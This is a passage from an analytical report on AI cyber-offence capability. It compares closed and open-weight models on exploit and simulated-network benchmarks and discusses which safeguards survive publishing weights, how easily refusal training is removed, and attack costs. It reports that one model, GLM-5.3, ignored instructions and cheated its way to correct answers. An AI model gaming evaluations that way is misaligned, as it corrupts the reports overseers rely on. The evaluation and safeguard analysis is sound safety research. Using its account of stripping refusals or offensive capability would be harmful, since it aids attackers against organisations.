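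OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits on its work. The new test counts only full code execution, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit that far, so the drop from 100% to 39% does not measure how much the model had memorised. The gap between the two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same recent flaws. GPT-6 Astra's score was more than three times even the higher of GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores.

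A larger academic benchmark, which covers V8, the Linux kernel and hundreds of other open-source targets, is harder for models. With the usual protections off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw within two hours in 157 of 898 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, without the usual time limit. The benchmark's creators told Epoch that only about 60 to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so GPT-6 Astra may already have exploited about two-thirds of the flaws that do.

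None of these scores shows that a model can go from finding an unknown flaw to building a working attack. OpenAI had experts test that separately. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Irregular reports that the model found a new flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran code on it. These are a few successes without success rates, but they are the closest match to what a capable attacker would want to do.

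### A flaw in cryptographic software

Mythos Preview has also found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who signed a file. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, a key that would have taken 2^128 operations to break would take only 2^64. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack threatened no real users. The researcher's involvement makes the result weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, but it shows that the model's skill extends beyond the programming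 mistakes that make up most of the other evidence.

### How many flaws software makers are fixing

Software makers have reported large increases in the flaws they find and fix. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing for some time. These figures all come from Anthropic's May update and reflect greater effort as well as better models.

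In open-source software, finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. The May figures below are from The Decoder and the November figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
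| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these may not be real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside review. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced patches.

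There are too few people to fix the flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws.

Each patch also shows attackers what was wrong with the software. ExploitBench gives models this information. A model that is poor at finding flaws could therefore still help an attacker break into organisations that are slow to update, and each new patch gives it another flaw to try to exploit.

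## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

The forecast is about time, but tests produce scores. To turn scores into months, a tester picks a test, finds the earliest closed model that did about as well on it as the open-weight model, and counts the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with a comparable score

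Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in early February, so it trailed by a little over four months on those tasks.

Measuring the gap in months lets people compare results from tests that are scored differently. A gap of six steps on a simulated network and a gap of ten percentage points on a set of puzzles can both be converted into the time closed models took to make that much progress. However, the number of months depends on which test people use, which dates they count from and what they accept as comparable.

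### How the tester's choices change the lag

A model's lag can differ by capability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 trails closed models by about six months overall and about four months in hacking.

Two hacking tests can also give different estimates of the gap. In August 2025, OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, less than three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking lists scores for both. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and Opus 4 scored 46.9. On CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and Opus 4 scored 66.7. Someone who looked only at Cybench could have concluded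 that open-weight models had almost caught up.

Tests that developers choose for their own announcements can understate the gap. Moonshot AI reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while GPT-6 Astra, then seven weeks old, scored 58.2%. But on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts.

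The choice of dates matters less. For Moonshot's two models, measuring the lag to the release of the weights rather than to the launch adds less than half a month. The closed model's date can be harder to determine, because a company may use a model internally for weeks, then give it to selected partners, and only later sell it to everyone.

"Comparable" is the least precise part of the method. An open-weight model usually scores between two closed ones, and the tester has to decide which one it matches. The choice mattered a great deal in 2026 because Mythos Preview was so much better than the models before it. If an open-weight model scores between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, matching it with Opus 4.6 instead of Mythos Preview makes its lag two months longer.

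The lag is measured from the earliest closed model that matches the open-weight model. A tester who compares the open-weight model with only one closed model may find them level, but an older closed model might have done just as well. In that case, the lag would be longer than the comparison suggests.

### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI first published an estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the best open-weight hacking model when they were released.

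AISI found that on the 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was comparable at all four difficulty levels to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

Both models were further behind on simulated networks. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models of its time, so DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test. AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test but fits DeepSeek V4-Pro only on narrow tasks.

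AISI trusts the seven-month lag on networks less than the four-month lag on narrow tasks because it has far fewer networks than tasks. One awkward step on a network can hold a model back, while one awkward task out of 70 barely changes the average. A stall may also reflect poor persistence rather than weak hacking skill. The network result is still more relevant to defenders, since an intruder has to complete the whole sequence of steps.

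AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It based this range on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September, and has not published those tests in detail. CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking offer a partial check. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored below Opus 4, released that May, on both Cybench and CVE-Bench. This implies a lag of at least five and a half months on those two tests, which is consistent with AISI's range.

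### Kimi K3 on networks and exploits

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a small selection of tests, and they called the results preliminary.

On The Last Ones, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, but that run was unusual. Given the overall average of 17, the other nine attempts reached about step 15 on average.

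Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April tests without completing the range. Matching K3 with Opus 4.6 gives a lag of about five and a half months to the publication of K3's weights. A tester who looked only at complete attacks could match K3 with Mythos Preview instead and report a lag of under four months. Opus 4.6 is the better match because K3 averaged 17 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22.

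K3 did much worse at exploit development. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and tests whether the model can exploit it. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws, while the top US models averaged 20.

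K3's score of zero is hard to convert into a lag, because a model that nearly succeeded would score the same as one that had no chance. The score shows only that K3 had not matched Mythos Preview, which had fully exploited 18 of the flaws. Open-weight models were therefore at least three and a half months behind on this test when Moonshot published K3's weights.

### CAISI's 400-point scale

CAISI also places models on a single scale of hacking ability. Its method resembles item response theory, a statistical approach to scoring exams that also underlies time horizons. The scale lets CAISI combine results from several benchmarks, including some that not every model has been tested on.

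The scale works in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten:

new odds = old odds × 10^(points gained / 400)

A model that solves a task 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1. Gaining 400 points would raise its odds to 10 to 1, a success rate of 91%. Another 400 points would raise them to 100 to 1, or 99%. On a harder task that the original model solves only 10% of the time, the first 400 points would raise its success rate to 53%. The same gain in points can therefore make a large difference on tasks near the limit of a model's ability and almost none on tasks it already solves almost every time.

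ExploitBench scores give a rough estimate of the gap. K3 scored 32.2% and the US models scored 76.2%. If these were simple success rates, the odds would be about 0.47 and 3.2, which differ by a factor of 6.7, or about 330 points. On the same assumption, K3 was about 70 points ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI's own figures would differ because it fits its scores to individual tasks.

The lag on this scale runs from the date when the trend line through the best US models passed the open-weight model's score. This method avoids choosing one closed model as the match, but it assumes fairly steady progress. If most of the progress came in one jump, the trend line gives little information about exactly when closed models reached a given level.

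K3's position on the scale is also less certain than other models' because CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone, but used tests from more areas of hacking for the others. K3 was apparently weaker at exploits than at crossing networks, so its position probably understates its general hacking ability.

### What Irregular found

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 through three sets of tests. K3 solved several of the self-contained technical tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting public exploit techniques.

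K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early part of an attack but never a whole one. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved a challenge in early 2026, roughly four to seven months before K3 did. A first success is a low standard, however, and closed models may have become far more reliable by the time K3 achieved one.

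In the third set, FrontierCyber, models look for vulnerabilities in real targets. K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes. Irregular concluded that K3 was limited more by its reliability and efficiency over a long operation than by its knowledge of security. That conclusion supports AISI's suspicion that network scores partly measure persistence, but it fits the ExploitBench result less well, because K3 failed to complete any of those tasks even though they are much shorter than a network attack.

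### GLM-5.3 and exploit development

Open-weight models did not fail on ExploitBench for long. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about three weeks after Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model, so they would have been published around the end of August.

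ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, which was released in June. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score, reaching 54.4%, or about 8.7 of the benchmark's 16 milestones. That is well above the 5.6 that Opus 4.8 averaged in Anthropic's tests but below the 10.8 of Mythos 5.

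The two benchmarks imply different lags for GLM-5.3. It matches a closed model less than three months older on CyberGym, but is clearly behind that model on ExploitBench. This is probably because CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, while ExploitBench also measures what the model can do with the flaw. ExploitBench is therefore the better test for version B of the forecast, which concerns exploit development.

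Z.ai had an obvious interest in high scores, but others have since tested the model. On 29 September, Anthropic's security researchers published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. They cited Anthropic's earlier prediction that other models would gain this ability and wrote, "But those models have now arrived." Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the result as close to Mythos Preview's but not equal to it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free rival, though the finding also makes its own model look less exceptional.

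Government testers have reached compatible conclusions. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with the size of the improvement Z.ai claimed.

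If GLM-5.3 falls between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at exploit development, and much nearer to Mythos Preview, its lag is between about five and seven months. The most useful missing figure is how many ExploitBench flaws GLM-5.3 fully exploited under the standard conditions, because version B's target is the 18 that Mythos Preview fully exploited. A score of 54.4% could come from fully exploiting some flaws and failing on others, or from getting about halfway on all of them.

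GLM-5.3 also did better than K3 on Irregular's multi-stage attacks. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some of its correct answers came from cheating. This does not cast doubt on the three completed scenarios, but it is a reason to check how GLM-5.3 got its high scores elsewhere, particularly in tests marked by a program.

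Z.ai's claims about finding flaws are harder to assess. The company said its trials with two universities and several Chinese security firms had uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities, more than 1,000 of them medium to high risk, in 269 software projects. Without knowing how much work the human experts did, readers cannot compare this total with what Mythos Preview found largely on its own.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

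On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, all with stronger security than The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI ran it as Moonshot offers it on its own service, and ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, so the comparison measures what the models can do when nothing blocks them.

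Doing Life, the easiest of the three networks, represents a small company that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software that scans continuously. The company has disabled weaker login methods, and its machines sign their network traffic cryptographically, which makes it harder for an intruder to tamper with messages or impersonate a machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step route.

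Doing Life Advanced starts the model outside the company with no login details, so the model must first break in, a stage of a real attack that The Last Ones leaves out. AISI made sure a way in existed by deliberately exposing a vulnerable website, which is the only target the model can see. The machines behind the website have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer permissions, so taking over one account gives an intruder less access.

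Zero Energy, which has no planted route, is the hardest. Each attempt on the Doing Life networks had a budget of 200 million tokens. Faisal gives the following results.

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 complete, average of 20 of 23 steps | 2 of 10 complete, average of 19 of 23 steps |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 complete | 0 of 10 complete, best attempt reached step 21 |
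| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro did slightly better on both Doing Life networks, but a difference of one complete attack in ten attempts could easily be chance. Average progress also suggests that the models are about equal. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro's seven failed attempts reached about step 19 on average, and Mythos 5's eight reached about step 18. AISI found their average progress on the Advanced version comparable too.

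The Zero Energy results add little to the comparison, because two models that both score zero may still differ in ability. They do show that both models trail GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. When AISI published its December results, GPT-6 Astra had been out for three months, and no open-weight model was known to have matched it on this network.

The defences on the Doing Life networks make these results more relevant to real companies than those from The Last Ones. AISI found that both models could work around the antivirus software. But nobody monitored either network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and neither network used cloud services. Martin quotes AISI's caution that "Neither range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

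Faisal counts about four and a half months from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the launch of K3.1 Pro in October. The gap is nearly five months if it is measured to early November, when the weights were published. Both figures fall within the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in July, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

Both figures also assume that Mythos 5 was the first closed model at this level, but it may not have been. Epoch AI described it as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks. Mythos 5 completed Doing Life in only two of ten attempts, so AISI might not have been able to distinguish a slightly weaker model's result from that. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well, the lag is seven months, from 7 April to early November. Running Mythos Preview on the Doing Life networks would show whether it matches Mythos 5. The difference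 between a five-month and a seven-month lag matters little for version A of the forecast, which concerns simulated network attacks and has a deadline of April 2027.

AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on exploit development. An ExploitBench score for the model would be especially useful because K3, the model it is based on, did badly there. For now, the best open-weight results on networks and on exploits come from different models made by different companies. No single open-weight model has publicly matched the spring's best closed models at both, but anyone with enough computing power can download K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 and use each for what it does best.

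### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lags below run to the publication of the weights, except for DeepSeek V4-Pro, where they are AISI's own.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
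| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | About 5.5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Exploit development | Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 5 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | Mythos 5, possibly Mythos Preview | About 5 to 7 months |

On simulated networks alone, the lag seems to fall from nearly seven months for GLM-5.2 to five and a half for K3 and five for K3.1 Pro. The evidence for such a rapid decline is thin, because the K3.1 Pro comparison uses a different network from the other two, and the decline disappears if Mythos Preview is the right match for K3.1 Pro. There is stronger evidence that the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Since July, it has shown no clear trend.

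Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April that could have lengthened the lag, but open-weight developers took about as long to reproduce them as they had taken with smaller improvements. K3.1 Pro has matched a slightly stronger closed model on networks, and GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview on exploits.

### Weak elicitation and unreleased models

Testers may underrate an open-weight model if their setup does not suit it. Some models use far more tokens than others for the same work, and some become less capable as a session gets longer. Such a model may run out of tokens, or start to fail at the task, before the test has measured its full hacking skill.

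GLM-5.2's results fit this objection fairly well. It matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, which are short. On The Last Ones, it used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If the problem was the length of the session, an attacker with a better harness for GLM-5.2 could have got better results than AISI did, and the estimated lag of nearly seven months is too long.

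The objection is less convincing for K3's failure on ExploitBench, which usually limits turns rather than tokens, and where K3 could have succeeded on any of 41 separate tasks. It is also weaker for the December comparison, because AISI gave each model twice as many tokens as on The Last Ones and ran both in the same agent setup. If K3.1 Pro was poorly elicited there, it would be better than Mythos 5, and the lag would be shorter.

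Unreleased models, by contrast, make the gap larger than public comparisons show. AI companies finish and use models before announcing them, so the best announced model is always somewhat behind the best model that exists. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by late February, about six weeks before announcing it. If K3.1 Pro is about as good as Mythos Preview, the lag from internal use to open weights is more than eight months. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

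The right starting date depends on the question. A measure of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones should count from internal use on both sides, since Moonshot and Z.ai also have their models for some time before releasing them. A measure of how long defenders have to prepare should count from when they get access to the closed model, since they can't prepare with it before then.

### Distillation as an explanation for uneven skills

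K3 matched leading closed models on many general tests but not on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on the output of another, may be the reason. Distillation can transfer many of the stronger model's skills at much lower cost than developing them from scratch. But Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who collected answers from Claude would get very few examples of difficult exploits. The resulting model could be good at ordinary coding and still be poor at difficult exploits.

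According to The Decoder, the July results support this explanation. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so they measured abilities that are almost impossible for outsiders to reach through the public versions. If the explanation is correct, the filters on closed models slow down open-weight competitors as well as blocking criminals, and open-weight models should stay further behind in exploitation than in other skills.

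However, K3's uneven results may have a simpler explanation than distillation. Skill at exploitation seems to develop late, after a model has become very good at coding and long chains of reasoning, and K3 may not have reached that point. Closed models such as Opus 4.6 were also uneven at this stage, and distillation isn't needed to explain their results.

GLM-5.3 is also evidence against a lasting barrier. As far as anyone has shown, Z.ai had no more access to unfiltered Claude output than Moonshot did, yet its model could build complete exploits about a month after K3's weights were due. Moonshot's account of how it made K3.1 Pro is further evidence. The company says it gave K3 much more reinforcement learning (practising tasks and learning from the results) across hundreds of areas, and its announcement emphasises coding, 3D modelling and financial research. If K3.1 Pro turns out to be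 much better than K3 on ExploitBench, this extra practice would be a more likely cause than new material copied from closed models. The distillation explanation would become much more plausible if K3.1 Pro still scores near zero despite equalling Mythos 5 on networks.

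## What publishing the weights changes: safeguards, cost and hardware

The lag measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones when safeguards block neither. Outside a test laboratory, a criminal has to get access to Mythos 5 and then get past Anthropic's safeguards, but needs only enough hardware, or the money to rent some, to use Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Which safeguards survive publication

AISI points out that monitoring, bans and withdrawing a model all depend on the developer controlling access to it. So do classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Once the weights are published, nobody can apply these measures to every copy. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor them, but those customers can move to a less careful host or run a private copy.

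Other safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy includes them. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further, and AISI says that refusal training is often easy to reverse. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering is probably harder to undo than refusal training, because the user has to teach the model a skill it lacks.

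| Safeguard | Purpose | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects misuse | Works only on services that choose to do it |
| Classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | Work only on services that run them |
| Bans and withdrawal | Cut off one customer, or everyone | People can switch to another copy |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Stays in the weights, but users can often train it away |
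| Filtered training data | Keeps the model from learning dangerous skills | Stays in the weights and is probably harder to undo |

### How often open-weight models refused

In 2026, government testers encountered few refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those that involved working out what a program does without its source code, but not consistently enough to prevent AISI from completing the tests. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits or attempting attacks. K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Martin quotes AISI as saying "we did not need to jailbreak or modify it" (jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

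These results are weak evidence about how well refusal training survives publication, because the models had so little of it. Open weights also don't fully explain the results. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and according to Faisal, AISI ran K3.1 Pro through an API, a service that lets programs send requests to a hosted model. Moonshot could have used classifiers and bans on its own service, but nothing it had in place stopped the tests of K3. If the same was true of K3.1 Pro at its launch on 23 October, paying customers had access to its hacking skill almost two weeks before anyone could download it.

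Safeguards limit the hacking help people can get from closed models, though The Decoder may overstate this when it calls the models' full hacking skills nearly impossible to reach. At least one criminal has used closed models in real intrusions. Still, someone without special access might get more help with an attack from K3.1 Pro than from a closed model that scores higher in tests.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit K3.1 Pro

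Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data, which is used between initial training and the final stages, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

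Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This is hard to accept, because the reinforcement learning included security tasks, which gave the model direct practice.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the software's usual protections on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

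| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The right-hand column is an inference. Moonshot has not published its test, but all four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks. If that is the true number, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data removal. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. With 42 tasks, which would also fit the percentages, they would differ by at least the same percentage about a third of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that the removal had any effect, although one would expect some reduction. The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much too large to be chance.

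Even if the scores are exactly right, the removal had a small effect. Without it, the additional training would have raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. One likely reason is that exploit development depends heavily on general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro also uses the same base model as K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its initial training.

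AISI's December result showed that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so the removal did not keep the model below the level of the best closed models in June. The removal may still have reduced the model's skill on networks. AISI tested only the released version, and the unfiltered version might have done better or no differently.

The two results also cover different skills. AISI did not test exploit development, and outsiders cannot compare Moonshot's 81.0% with scores on public tests. Moonshot's test appears easier than ExploitBench, since K3 gained full control in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of ExploitBench's 41. The 81.0% score therefore does not prove that K3.1 Pro could match Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits on ExploitBench, the target for version B of the forecast.

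According to Maier, Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Staying behind those models sets no upper limit on capability, because the permitted level rises with every closed release. GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest network, had been public for three months by early December, so an open-weight model nearly as capable would now satisfy the rule.

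One developer's restraint has little effect if another publishes a model without the same limits. According to Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro.

### Whether filtering survives further training

The best evidence that filtering training data can give lasting protection comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and filtering caused no measurable loss of ability in other subjects. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous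 information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

Moonshot's removal of material will probably be less effective than the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues. They filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot removed material at later stages. K3.1 Pro is also about 400 times larger than their models. Perhaps most important, much of the danger in biology comes from specific facts that a model may never see if they are filtered out, whereas a model that is already excellent at coding has most of what it needs for hacking and could read much of the rest in public documentation during an attack.

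Before OpenAI released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, it trained the model further to make it as good as possible at capture-the-flag hacking exercises (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model available at the time. So further training does not turn every open-weight model into a frontier attacker, and a model's general ability seems to set a limit. This is less reassuring for K3.1 Pro, whose general ability is much greater than that of gpt-oss. Nobody has published a test of whether further training would restore the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed.

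### What an attack costs to run

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to use. In July, AISI estimated the cost of runs on its simulated networks and of narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Model | 100-million-token network run | Narrow task, compared with an older closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) |
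| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

These are estimates from the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have been different.

DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much per network run as the two Claude models, but this doesn't measure the cost of a successful attack. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network, Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, and both open-weight models got less far on average. Cost per success can't be calculated for a model that never succeeds. The narrow-task figures are a fairer comparison because both models always succeeded.

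K3.1 Pro can complete network attacks, and its successful runs cost about $42 each. AISI appears to have averaged the cost of only the successful runs, rather than dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. Martin gives the figure for "each successful attack", and Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that successful runs cost about $42 on average.

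An attacker also has to pay for the failures. If s is the average cost of a successful run, f the average cost of a failed one and p the chance of success, then

expected cost per success = s + f × (1 − p) / p

The last part of the formula is the average number of failures before each success, (1 − p) / p, multiplied by the cost of each failure, f. AISI has not published f. A failed run may cost more than a successful one, because the model can keep going until it uses up its budget of 200 million tokens. The table below uses K3.1 Pro's success rates and assumes that failed runs cost either the same as successful ones or twice as much.

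| Network | Success rate | Cost per success if failures cost $42 | Cost per success if failures cost $84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 30% | $140 | $238 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 10% | $420 | $798 |

These figures are rough. On Doing Life, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so even if every run cost the same, each success could cost between about $65 and $600. All of these amounts are small compared with what a human expert would charge for the same work.

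An open-weight model that is cheap to run is not necessarily the cheapest way to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, at a median cost of $168, which is about K3.1 Pro's likely cost per success on a much easier network. However, a criminal using GPT-6.2 Astra would face its safeguards, which AISI had disabled.

K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a third less than K3, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026).

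### What hardware K3.1 Pro needs

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). This reduces the computation needed but does much less to reduce the memory, because different tokens use different parts of the model and all of those parts must be quickly available.

The size of the weights depends on their precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. 问舟 gives a size of about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the model as 8-bit, which would make the weights about 2.8 terabytes. A common type of data-centre graphics processor has 80 gigabytes of memory.

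| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte processors needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
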